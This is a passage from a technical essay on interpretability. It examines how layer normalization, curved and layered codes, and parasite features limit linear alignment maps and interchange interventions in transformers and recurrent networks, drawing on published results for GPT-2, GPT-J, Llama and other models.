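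The step from (3, 0) to (3, 4) also shows a limit of the earlier result about null spaces. The vector (0, 4) lies in the null space of a component that reads only the first coordinate, so adding it to the normalized state would not change the reading. Adding it to the raw stream reduces the reading by 40%, because it increases the divisor.

Trained models use this effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* describes "entropy neurons", which act through the final normalization. In GPT-2 small, they write almost entirely to about a dozen of the 768 dimensions, which lengthens the final state and shrinks all the log-odds by the same factor. If the log-odds between two tokens fell from 1.41 to 0.85, for example, the favoured token's probability would drop from 80% to 70%. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once letting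 the divisor respond and once holding it fixed. Holding the divisor fixed did not significantly change the replacement's effect on the loss for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made the effect much smaller for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving little of it.

### Variables stored in the length of the state

Multiplying h by a positive number multiplies s(h) by the same number, so normalization erases the length of the state. If the state is v(1, 0), with v positive, then v is linearly readable from the raw stream and a rotation can isolate it, but no component can respond to v because each reads the state after normalization. A transformer therefore cannot directly read a code that uses only magnitude, although some recurrent networks do.

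The variable is not necessarily lost, since the stream itself still has its original length. If an MLP layer adds the constant vector (0, 1), the state becomes (v, 1), and the next component receives a first coordinate of

√2 · v/√(v² + 1)

This is 1.00, 1.26 and 1.34 for v = 1, 2 and 3, so v now affects what the component reads. Nothing is added to the state after the last block. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) prove in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* that rescaling this final state cannot change the loss, apart from the effect of the tiny constant under the square root.

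What survives normalization is the size of one part of the state relative to another. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, analyse a single attention layer that counts the spaces in a text. The layer's output points in the direction of A + nC, where n is the count, A comes from a marker at the end of the text and C from each space. Normalization turns the count into an angle. If A and C are perpendicular and C is ω times as long as A, a suitably scaled linear read gives

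n/√(1 + ω²n²)

This is never exactly n, but it can be close enough to round to n. With ω = 0.001, a count of 100 gives 99.50. A smaller ω makes the read more nearly linear but brings the angles closer together, so the read needs larger weights to separate them.

### Computing with normalization alone

Normalization can also make a variable linearly readable. Let a and b each be +1 or −1, and let the raw state be (a + b, 1). No weighted sum of this state shows whether a and b are equal, but RMSNorm turns the second coordinate into

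√2/√((a + b)² + 1)

which is 0.63 when a and b are equal and 1.41 when they differ. An attention head's value matrix or the output layer can now read equality from that single coordinate. The earlier conclusion that the value-output path cannot make a variable linearly readable therefore applies to the normalized stream, but not to the raw stream on which alignment maps usually act.

*On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses essentially the same construction for the exclusive-or problem. It also proves that a network of only linear layers and LayerNorm, with three neurons per layer and enough layers, can assign any labels to any finite set of distinct inputs.

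For two labels, the proof first places all the inputs on a line. It then moves the origin to the midpoint between the leftmost point and the next point with the same label. Appending a constant coordinate c and normalizing gives a coordinate proportional to c/√(t² + c²), where t is the position on the line. Since t and −t give the same value, this folds the line in half and the two points coincide. All the points between them have the other label, and no points lie further left, so the fold never merges points with different labels. Repeating this reduces the number of distinct points until a threshold can separate the two labels.

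The same paper tested how well such networks could memorize random labels for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. A linear classifier reached 18.5% accuracy on its training images, while the best network with LayerNorm reached 55.9%. Networks with batch normalization, which divides by statistics of a batch of inputs instead of a single state, did not beat the linear classifier.

*Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, describes the two basic operations as stretching and folding. If a coordinate represents temperature, stretching can separate hot from cold, and folding can separate both extremes from ordinary temperatures.

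There is a strict limit to what one normalization can do, however. Suppose the state moves along a straight line, h = p + tq. Apart from a constant, any linear read of the normalized state then has the form

(αt + β)/√(At² + Bt + C)

The sign of the reading's derivative depends on an expression that is linear in t, so the reading can change direction at most once. A network with one LayerNorm between two linear layers cannot approximate cos(πx), which changes direction repeatedly, however wide the LayerNorm is (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *Parallel Layer Normalization for Universal Approximation*). Many small normalizations side by side can approximate any continuous function, but a standard transformer normalizes the whole stream at once, so each reader gets at most one change of direction before its own nonlinearity.

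Theorists use normalization in proofs about what transformers can compute. When attention averages over i positions, it often produces x/i where the computation needs x. The "layer-norm hash" in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) solves this by normalizing the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i), which gives the same result for every i. The dot product of the hashes of two numbers q and k is

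(qk + 1)/√((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

and this equals 1 only when q = k. An attention head can therefore test whether numbers computed at different positions match. This use depends on normalization erasing length. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) still relies on the hash for some of its constructions.

### Is the divisor nearly constant?

All these constructions use only a few coordinates. A defender of linear readout can reply that real streams have hundreds or thousands, so no single variable changes the divisor much. In the equality example, adding 766 coordinates of size 1 reduces the difference between the two readings to about 0.26%.

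The reply is correct if the state's length stays nearly constant. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization*, work out what happens when a state consists of a varying part z and a constant coordinate M. After a fixed rescaling, RMSNorm multiplies z by

1/√(1 + |z|²/M²)

so its departure from a linear function shrinks in proportion to 1/M². If the varying part is at most a tenth as long as the constant one, the factor stays between 0.995 and 1. The theorem says only that networks can be built this way. For trained models, Heimersheim cites earlier observations that the standard deviation of the stream varies little between inputs, except at the first token and at end-of-text tokens. At the first position in GPT-2 Medium, the stream is nearly ten times as long as elsewhere.

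*Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* found that the length also grows with depth, by about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL, or roughly eightfold over 48 layers. After normalization, a vector written early and left unchanged therefore has about an eighth of its original strength in the last layers. But if the growth is similar for all inputs, each layer's read can still be nearly linear.

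I think the reply is right about the state as a whole, but not about small parts of it. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, and one attention head contributes 0.1 of that. With a fixed divisor, removing the head lowers the logit to 9.9. If the removal also shrinks the divisor by 0.5%, the logit becomes 9.9/0.995 ≈ 9.95, which halves the head's apparent effect.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured errors of this kind in GPT-2 small. They removed each attention head's output from the final state and compared the true change in the correct token's logit with an estimate that held the divisor fixed. The average error was 49% of the average true effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) similarly reports that after a head was removed, the change in the divisor restored a significant part of what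 the model had lost, even with every other later output frozen.

An interchange intervention on a variable that occupies a small part of the state could have the same problem. Swapping the variable also changes the divisor slightly, which rescales everything else the component reads, and this may have as large an effect as the variable itself.

### Removing normalization from GPT-2

Replacing the divisor with a constant tests more directly how much models rely on it. Heimersheim found that doing this to every normalization layer in GPT-2 small at once broke the model irreparably. Its loss stayed far above 20 or became undefined, whereas guessing uniformly among the model's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8.

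Replacing the divisors gradually, with fine-tuning throughout, worked much better. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the best model had a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model fine-tuned the same way with normalization intact. Heimersheim handled the value path separately from the queries and keys because it seemed more sensitive to a fixed divisor.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced each divisor with its average and fine-tuned before moving on to the next. Kanavalau and colleagues faded out all the divisors together, and in one version kept the final normalization. The losses on OpenWebText were as follows, with lower numbers better:

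| GPT-2 model | Normalization kept | All divisors fixed | All but the final divisor fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 |

The first two columns of losses come from Baroni and colleagues, and the last from Kanavalau and colleagues. Fixing all the divisors in GPT-2 XL raises the loss by 0.025, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by about 2.5%. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. On another dataset, the XL model's predictions for a few sequences were so wrong and overconfident that they raised its average loss to 130.

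Kanavalau and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on simple stories, gradually removing the internal divisors. These models had losses 0.7% to 1.5% higher than those of ordinary models.

These results show that a language model can do nearly as well without nonlinear normalization, but fine-tuning changed the weights and the states, so they don't establish that the original GPT-2 reads its stream almost linearly. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, the length of the first token's state fell from about 3,600 to between 300 and 500. The failure when all the divisors became constant at once suggests that the original model depends on divisors that vary, at least to keep states of very different lengths on a common scale.

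The fine-tuned models also lost the mechanism that regulates confidence. Baroni and colleagues found that the three main entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium no longer had any effect, and that the model's predictions became more confident overall. The original model does use the divisor to regulate confidence, but the small rise in loss suggests that language modelling depends on this only slightly.

*Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2025) replaces normalization with tanh(αx), applied to each coordinate separately. The resulting transformers matched or beat ordinary ones. Transformers can therefore work without normalization, but tanh is also nonlinear, so each input projection still receives a nonlinear function of the residual stream.

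Removing layer normalization makes the first step of each layer linear, but GPT-2 still does not respond linearly to changes in its residual stream. Baroni and colleagues swapped residual stream states between prompts in GPT-2 small and compared the results with a gradient-based linear approximation. The approximation was no more accurate in the model without normalization, so most of its error probably came from the attention and MLP layers that follow.

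## Variables that trained networks encode nonlinearly and read over several layers

Each layer after a state works on the previous layer's output, so a variable that no single layer could extract may still affect the network's output if several layers decode it in steps. Researchers have found curved and layered codes in trained networks, and some seem to need several layers to decode. Many of the curved codes still fit a linear alignment map.

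### Unpacking a code step by step

Suppose an early layer packs twelve variables, each +1 or −1, into one coordinate:

h = v₁ + v₂/3 + v₃/9 + … + v₁₂/3¹¹

The terms after the first add up to less than ½, so h has the same sign as v₁ and lies more than ½ away from zero. Two ReLU neurons can then recover v₁:

v₁ = 2 · ReLU(h + ½) − 2 · ReLU(h − ½) − 1

The layer writes v₁ to a free coordinate and subtracts it from h. This leaves v₂/3 + v₃/9 + …, the same kind of code at a third of the size, so the next layer can multiply by 3 and recover v₂ in the same way. After twelve layers, with 24 neurons in total, all twelve variables are linearly readable.

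A single layer needs far more neurons to reach v₁₂. If we list the 4,096 possible states in order of h, v₁₂ changes sign at every step, 4,095 times in all. With N ReLU neurons, a layer can only produce a function of h made of at most N + 1 straight segments, and each segment crosses zero at most once. So N must be at least 4,094. A ReLU network the size of GPT-2 small has twelve MLP layers of 3,072 neurons, enough to unpack v₁₂ in sequence but not in one layer. (This ignores normalization, and in practice noise would swamp v₁₂, which contributes only 1/177,147 to h. With six variables, the figures are 62 neurons in one layer or 12 spread over six.)

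Which variables are usable therefore depends on how many layers follow the state. In the final state, which only the output layer reads, a threshold on h recovers v₁ and none of the others. Each two-neuron layer added between the state and the output makes one more variable usable. Counting everything the remaining layers could extract would mean that an early state contains nearly anything the network goes on to compute, while counting only what a single layer could extract would miss v₁₂. No linear alignment map can separate even v₁ from v₂, because they share one coordinate.

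### A circle, and an angle with a radius

A curved code need not cause this problem. Suppose a state stores the day of the week as an angle θ and some other variable as y:

x = (cos θ, sin θ, y)

A linear alignment map can assign the first two coordinates to the day, even though the angle θ is not a weighted sum of the coordinates. An interchange intervention then combines the source's cos θ and sin θ with the base's y, which gives the state for the source's day and the base's y. The shape of the curve doesn't matter, because the swap replaces the whole plane. A weighted sum can also pick out each day, as with the Fourier codes for modular division.

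Now suppose that one plane stores two variables, an angle and a radius:

x = (r cos θ, r sin θ)

Let r be 1 or 2 and θ be 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. A linear map that gives each variable its own subspace has to assign one dimension to each. Swapping r then moves the base along a fixed direction, by an amount proportional to w · (source − base) for some fixed vector w.

If the base is (1, 0), with radius 1 and angle 0°, and the two sources are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), both with radius 2, then swapping in either source's radius should produce (2, 0). But a linear swap changes the base by a linear function of the source minus the base, which is (1, 0) for the first source and (−3, 0) for the second. The two changes therefore point in opposite directions or are both zero, so at least one result is wrong.

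Letting the later layers tolerate some error does not help. Suppose they accept any state longer than 1.5 and within 45° of the correct angle. All such states have a first coordinate above 1.06, but one of the two swaps leaves that coordinate at 1 or less.

A nonlinear map to polar coordinates separates the two variables perfectly. Yet this code counts as linear under Olah's definition in the Anthropic update, where a feature's intensity is its length along a ray and a change in meaning is a change in angle. A network can therefore satisfy that definition even when no linear alignment map can separate its variables, provided the algorithm treats intensity as a separate variable.

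Linear maps can therefore handle a curved variable that has a subspace to itself. They have difficulty when several variables share a subspace and the change needed for one depends on another, or when the variables lie along the same directions.

### The Othello exchange

An early dispute about nonlinear codes concerned whether a small transformer, trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, encoded the board in its states. Li and colleagues concluded in 2022 that it did, but nonlinearly. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, linear probes trained to tell black discs from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues instead trained linear probes to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's, and accuracy reached 99% at the fourth layer.

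A little algebra explains how both results can be true. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then

m = cp

is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and it follows that c = mp. If the network stores m and p in separate coordinates, a disc's colour is their product, so no weighted sum can recover it, as with e₂ in the hierarchical equality example.

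A linear alignment map would therefore do badly on an algorithm whose variables are black and white, but could do well on one whose variables are mine and yours. Nanda and colleagues fixed this by changing the variable and keeping the probe linear. An MLP probe can decode both descriptions of the board, so a researcher using one would have no reason to look for the better description. This is a good argument for trying linear maps first and, when one fails, considering that the variable may be wrong. The result does not show that the network can't use colour, since an MLP layer can multiply m by p.

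### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features in ordinary language models that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into either statistically independent parts or parts that never occur together. For example, the latitude and longitude of places might split into independent parts, and a list of dog breeds might split into parts that never occur together.

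To find candidates, they grouped similar directions learned by sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined measure of irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

They then asked whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". There were 49 questions about days and 144 about months:

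| Model | Days correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic, so finding a circle in a model does not show that the model calculates with it. In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to the states at the day or month token, moved the state to the position of another day or month on the circle, and set the rest of the state to its average over the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state did.

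They also tried the plane that the autoencoder found without any labels. At layer 8 of Mistral, the logit for the substituted day's answer was then higher than the logit for the original answer by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a difference of 2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect. They also moved the state to many combinations of angle and radius, and concluded from the answers that Mistral encodes the day in the angle.

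These circles are compatible with linear alignment maps. Engels and colleagues titled an early version of their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. After a discussion with other researchers, they added "one-dimensionally" to the title and a footnote agreeing that the features are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

The intervention was more lenient than an interchange intervention, however. It averaged away everything else at that token, so it shows that the plane is enough to determine the day, but not that a swap would leave other variables intact. There is one reason to doubt that it always would. The plots of autoencoder features also contained an "intensity" direction, and the circle's radius grew along it. Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of the whole structure as a cone:

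x = (r cos θ, r sin θ, r)

Here r is linearly readable from the third coordinate, but swapping the first two coordinates copies the source's radius as well as its day. If the source has r = 1 and the base has r = 2, the result lies off the cone. The error is small when the source and base have similar intensities, and the main intervention avoided the problem by using a fixed radius.

### Numbers on a helix

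Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three transformers. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They modelled the state at the token for a number a as

h = C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …)

where C is a fitted matrix and the periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100. One term grows in a straight line and the others go round in circles, so they call the curve a generalized helix. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, for instance, and 37 and 47 share a point on it.

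The helix has nine terms, so it spans at most nine dimensions of the residual stream. If those dimensions encode no other variable, a linear alignment map can assign them all to *a*.

To test the fit, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the state at that number's token, and measured how far the correct answer's logit rose. They compared the true state with the fitted helix, with the state's first nine principal components (the directions of greatest variation), and with a polynomial in a that also had nine terms:

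| Task | True state | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix does well for addition and subtraction. The principal components do better in the last three tasks, which suggests that the state contains information about a number that the helix doesn't capture. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect, so the formula cannot fit just any data.

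The study also traces how GPT-J adds two numbers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLP layers 14–18 build a helix for a + b, and MLP layers 19–27 turn it into logits. The inputs to the important neurons depend mostly on a and b separately before layer 19, and mostly on a + b from layer 19 on.

The middle stage has to be nonlinear. Write α and β for the angles of a and b on one of the circles. The sum's position depends on

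cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and over all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, no weighted sum of the two helices has any correlation with this quantity. Several layers therefore share the work of producing something that was not linearly readable at the start. Whether they need to share it is another matter. Twenty neurons in one layer can already multiply two numbers quite accurately, and each MLP layer of GPT-J has 16,384. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication itself, so we don't know why it takes five layers.

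For an alignment map, the layer where a variable is encoded matters more than whether the encoding is curved. Researchers can use a linear map to look for a and b before layer 14 and for the helix of a + b after layer 18. A sufficiently powerful nonlinear map could add a and b itself and produce that helix at layer 14, which would place a + b several layers too early.

The helix is also evidence that training doesn't always settle on the code that is easiest to read. The model could use the helix's linear term to compute a + b as a weighted sum, with no multiplication. In preliminary tests, though, this would have made GPT-J considerably less accurate, because that term is noisy. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the choice to people using decimal digits instead of a slide rule.

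### Order of magnitude as position

Some recurrent networks learn a code that linear maps don't capture. Recurrent networks read a sequence one token at a time and store all the information they retain in a single state vector. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained one common type, the gated recurrent unit, to repeat up to nine random tokens drawn from thirty symbols. Networks of every size learned the task, repeating 95% to 100% of sequences exactly.

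They first tried a version of DAS that learns both a rotation and the number of dimensions to give each position. It worked on the largest networks and failed completely on the smallest. Giving each pair of neighbouring positions its own subspace helped only in the middle sizes. In the small networks they noticed that the gates, which control how much of each new token enters the state, closed gradually and all together. That suggested a state of roughly this form:

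h = s₁E(t₁) + s₂E(t₂) + s₃E(t₃) + …

E(t) is a vector for token t, the same at every position, and the scales s₁, s₂, s₃ shrink from one position to the next. To replace a token at position j, they added s_j(E(new) − E(old)) to the state. The table gives the share of interventions that produced the intended sequence:

| Dimensions of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
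| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each neighbouring pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scale for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one token to read the next. The output layer picks out the token with the largest scale. The network then receives that token as its next input and removes it from the state, so the next token dominates. This is close to the twelve-variable code at the start of the section, with time steps in place of layers. Neither a linear probe nor an MLP probe could recover the whole sequence at once from the 64-dimensional state. A recurrent decoder that did not receive its own outputs as inputs also failed. A probe designed to remove each token before reading the next was right 98% of the time.

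The code meets the condition of composition as addition, because the change needed at one position does not depend on the tokens at the others. Linear maps still fail because all the positions use the same directions.

The success of the magnitude-based intervention doesn't by itself show that a network uses a magnitude-based code, because the intervention also scores 94% on the largest network, where separate subspaces score 100%. But it is much less flexible than a general nonlinear map, since it has only one vector per symbol and a simple formula for the scales. It did significantly worse on small networks that store positions linearly because they generate the sequence without receiving their own outputs. When its scales were held to a fixed pattern, its accuracy at 64 dimensions fell from 87% to 21%. Together with the failure of DAS on the same networks, these results are convincing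 evidence of a magnitude-based code.

Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, though they suspect that such codes could appear there too. In a transformer, normalization would erase the overall length of the state, but not the relative sizes of its parts. The small networks they tested were also under unusual pressure, because they had to keep 270 combinations of symbol and position apart in as few as 48 dimensions. A transformer can look up an earlier token at that token's own position, so it has less need to pack a whole sequence into one vector.

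### Manifold studies since 2025

Later work has described more variables as manifolds (curves or surfaces within the space of states). The survey lists several examples from 2025. Modell and colleagues also reported that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent days and months as circles, and Lei and Cooper found that Llama 3 70B represents the periodic table as a spiral. Walker and colleagues described features in a vision model and GPT-2 Large by their closeness to central points rather than by directions. In 2026, Shaffy and colleagues described a count that normalization turns into an angle between two vectors.

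The survey treats these geometries as counterexamples to the strong claim that every feature is a linear direction. They are much weaker evidence against linear alignment maps. A circle, spiral or counting arc fits such a map as long as nothing else occupies its subspace, and a description of the shape does not settle that. Even closeness to a point may be linear in practice. The squared distance from x to a point c is

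|x|² + |c|² − 2c · x

and if normalization gives every state the same length, only the last term varies.

A manifold can require more dimensions than its shape suggests. In 2024 Olah warned that what looks like noise around a clean circle may be essential for telling neighbouring points apart. In the number helix, for example, the vectors for 37 and 38 have a cosine similarity of 0.998 on the circle with period 100, 0.81 on the circle with period 10, and 0.31 on the circle with period 5. With period 2, they point in opposite directions. A map that kept only the period-100 circle would lose most of what separates neighbouring numbers.

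The remedy is to assign more dimensions to the variable, but this also makes it easier for the map to produce effects that don't reflect the model's own computation. *Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, reports that DAS with linear maps found spurious variables in two-digit addition. Finding a variable that fits a linear subspace is therefore not enough to show that the model uses it.

Failing to find a linear code also doesn't show that a network uses a nonlinear one. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found linear codes for relations whose terms often occur together in text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. The models may encode the rarer relations in some other way, or may not have learned them well.

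### The third layer of the equality network

Sutter and colleagues found that linear and nonlinear maps can give different results on the same network. In their hierarchical equality network, the IIA of orthogonal maps falls substantially in the last of the three hidden layers, whether the algorithm computes both equalities or only the first. With RevNets, which are nonlinear, IIA stays close to perfect in every hidden layer.

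The linear map may miss a real variable because the network has re-encoded it in a nonlinear form by the third layer. The information is still there, since no two of 1,280,000 random inputs produced the same state at any layer. Alternatively, the RevNet may supply the variable itself, as it must when it reaches over 80% IIA on an untrained network.

The component that reads the third layer favours the second reading. By the paper's definition of the network, the output layer takes weighted sums of the third layer's state. With only two possible answers, everything depends on whether one such sum is positive. A linear alignment map divides the state into perpendicular parts, so after a swap of the first equality, this sum has the form

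f(source) + g(base)

The algorithm requires T when the first equality in the source has the same value as the second equality in the base. Take two sources, with first equality true (+) and false (−), and two bases, with second equality true (+) and false (−). The four swaps require

f(+) + g(+) > 0 and f(−) + g(−) > 0

f(+) + g(−) < 0 and f(−) + g(+) < 0

Adding the two expressions in the first row gives the same total as adding those in the second, so the four conditions cannot all hold. At least one swap in every four fails, and the IIA cannot exceed 75% when true and false are equally common. The same limit applies to swaps of the second equality, or of both at once. (If a ReLU came between the swap and the output layer, it would not apply.)

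No linear alignment map could therefore have succeeded in the third layer, however clearly the network stored the two equalities there. A RevNet succeeds because its inverse combines the source's equality with the base's before the state reaches the output layer, which nothing later in the network could do. At that depth the network can no longer compare the equalities as two separate variables and can use only the answer. The same variables could be usable one layer earlier, where a ReLU layer still follows.

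Distances between states are consistent with this. In the first layer, the closest pair of states with different answers was about twice as far apart as the closest pair with different values of the equalities. In the third layer, it was about six times as far apart. The network seems to separate states by answer more strongly in later layers, although these are minimum distances and vary a good deal between samples.

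Their results for the task (a ∧ b) ∨ (b ∧ c) are harder to interpret. During ordinary training, the linear IIA for the algorithm that computes a ∧ b and b ∧ c first rose in the last two layers and then fell, while IIA with RevNets stayed near 100%. Sutter and colleagues hypothesize that the network started with a simple code and moved to a nonlinear one. The bound above does not explain the fall, because a linear output layer can compute OR from two separate contributions. The network may instead have stopped using this algorithm's variables, since the alternative algorithm had higher linear IIA in the trained network.

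Testing on different inputs can sometimes distinguish the two interpretations. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the map on different sets of names in indirect object identification, RevNets no longer found an alignment in the untrained 410-million-parameter Pythia model, so their earlier success there had apparently depended on familiar names. In the trained model, RevNets still scored 100%, and linear maps scored reasonably high. In the equality task, however, RevNets succeeded on untrained networks even though the test inputs were new random vectors, so a map that generalizes to new inputs can still be doing the computation itself.

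## Information that is linearly readable but not used

A network can use information that no weighted sum recovers, and its state can also contain information that a weighted sum recovers almost perfectly but no later layer uses. This unused information is a problem because linear alignment maps can turn it into a variable that appears to control the network's output.

### How a linear map joins two directions

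*Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, explains how this happens. A state often has a discriminative direction that separates inputs with some property from inputs without it. It may also have a steering direction, along which moving the state changes the output predictably. A linear map can join these directions even if the network never connects them. A swap then takes the difference between two inputs along the discriminative direction and moves the state along the steering direction. The paper calls the resulting variable a parasite feature.

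Their example starts with an ordinary English language model that continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is", because both subjects are singular. Suppose we add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, but give it no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. We then test an absurd algorithm that outputs a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one.

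Two coordinates are enough to see what goes wrong. Let g be the added neuron, and let n be −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one. The model continues with "are" when n is positive and "is" when n is negative. The state (g, n) is (−1, −1) for "man" and (1, −1) for "woman". Now take the alignment map

z₁ = g,  z₂ = n − g

This map is linear, and it is invertible because n = z₁ + z₂. We assign z₁ to the algorithm's gender variable. A swap replaces z₁ and keeps z₂, so n has to change by the same amount as g:

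| Base | Source | Required verb | State after the swap | Model's verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | man | is | (−1, −1) | is |
| man | woman | are | (1, 1) | are |
| woman | man | is | (−1, −3) | is |
| woman | woman | are | (1, −1) | is |

Both swaps between different genders give the required verb, even though replacing "man" with "woman" in the sentence itself never changes the verb. The map alone creates the link between gender and number, by holding n − g fixed instead of n. Requiring linear readability would not have excluded this map, since g is linearly readable.

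Sutter and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the two classes of input lie more than D from zero, on opposite sides, along the discriminative direction. Suppose also that the output is settled once the state's steering coordinate is above T or below −T. Let M be the largest size of that coordinate in any ordinary state, G the smallest distance from an ordinary state to a threshold, and S the widest scatter within one class along the discriminative direction. If the map moves the state κ units along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative one, it is enough that

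2Dκ ≥ M + T and Sκ < G

The first condition ensures that swaps between classes cross the threshold, and the second ensures that swaps within a class do not. A suitable κ exists whenever G/S > (M + T)/2D, so parasites are easy to build when classes are tight and well separated.

The theorem also requires the network's ordinary answers to match the algorithm's, though this isn't among its listed assumptions. Swapping an input with itself changes nothing under any alignment map, so the last row of the table must fail, and the gender algorithm's IIA can't exceed 75% here. In their experiment on this algorithm, Sutter and colleagues instead measured how much each swap changed the odds of a singular versus a plural verb.

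A rotation has less freedom because it must read and write along the same vector. The best rotation for this example uses the direction halfway between the two axes, but swapping "woman" into "man" then moves n only from −1 to 0, which is exactly on the boundary. If the gender neuron took the values −2 and +2 instead, the same rotation would move n to +1 and the swap would succeed. This is why the paper's theorem for rotations requires D > M + T. The theorem also requires a limit on the scatter within each class. Its proof subtracts the steering direction where it should add it, but this is easy to fix. General invertible matrices can separate overlapping variables that no rotation can, but this freedom also makes it easier for them to create parasites.

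### Parasites in pretrained models

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasites in the residual streams of pretrained models, using two kinds of linear map. One was the ordinary DAS rotation, with one dimension for the variable. The other, which they call rotation+linear, rotates the whole state and then applies an invertible matrix to two of its coordinates. The swap replaces one of these two coordinates. In practice, they restricted the matrix to stretching or shrinking the plane of the two coordinates along two perpendicular axes.

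The gender algorithm was tested on Pythia-1B by intervening at the last token of the subject, with 400 sentence pairs for training and 50 for testing. Rotation+linear maps shifted the verb strongly in many layers, while rotations had a weaker but noticeable effect. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation+linear map multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 17, and the best rotation by about 8. In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation did just as well as the best rotation+linear map, multiplying the odds by about 13 compared with about 12.

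The other main experiment used a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, unlike the gender algorithm. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. One plausible algorithm adds the ones digits, records whether to carry a one, and adds the carry to the tens. With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. An interpretability benchmark had included this variable, but rotations could not find it. Rotation+linear maps found it, most successfully at layer 20.

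Sutter and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the sum by a number other than 10. No sensible method of addition changes the sum by 3 when there is a carry. Yet for every number from 1 to 9, the map produced the intended answer in at least 96.6% of swaps. Success with 10 is therefore very weak evidence that the model itself uses the carry to change the sum by 10.

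They also removed the two dimensions that the map had found. The model's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. This small drop is consistent with the other evidence that the model doesn't use the plane, but it isn't proof, because other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss. The model may still represent the carry elsewhere, or in a form that these maps can't isolate.

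Moving the state to different points in the plane showed this more directly. In both experiments, the two classes of input were separated along one diagonal, in a region where the output did not change. The output changed along the other diagonal. But when the researchers trained a map on real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

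In a third example, Llama classified the sentiment of reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. The adjectives should have decided the answer, but a rotation+linear map controlled it using the difference between entertainment and food nouns. The map multiplied the odds of the intended label by about 37 on average.

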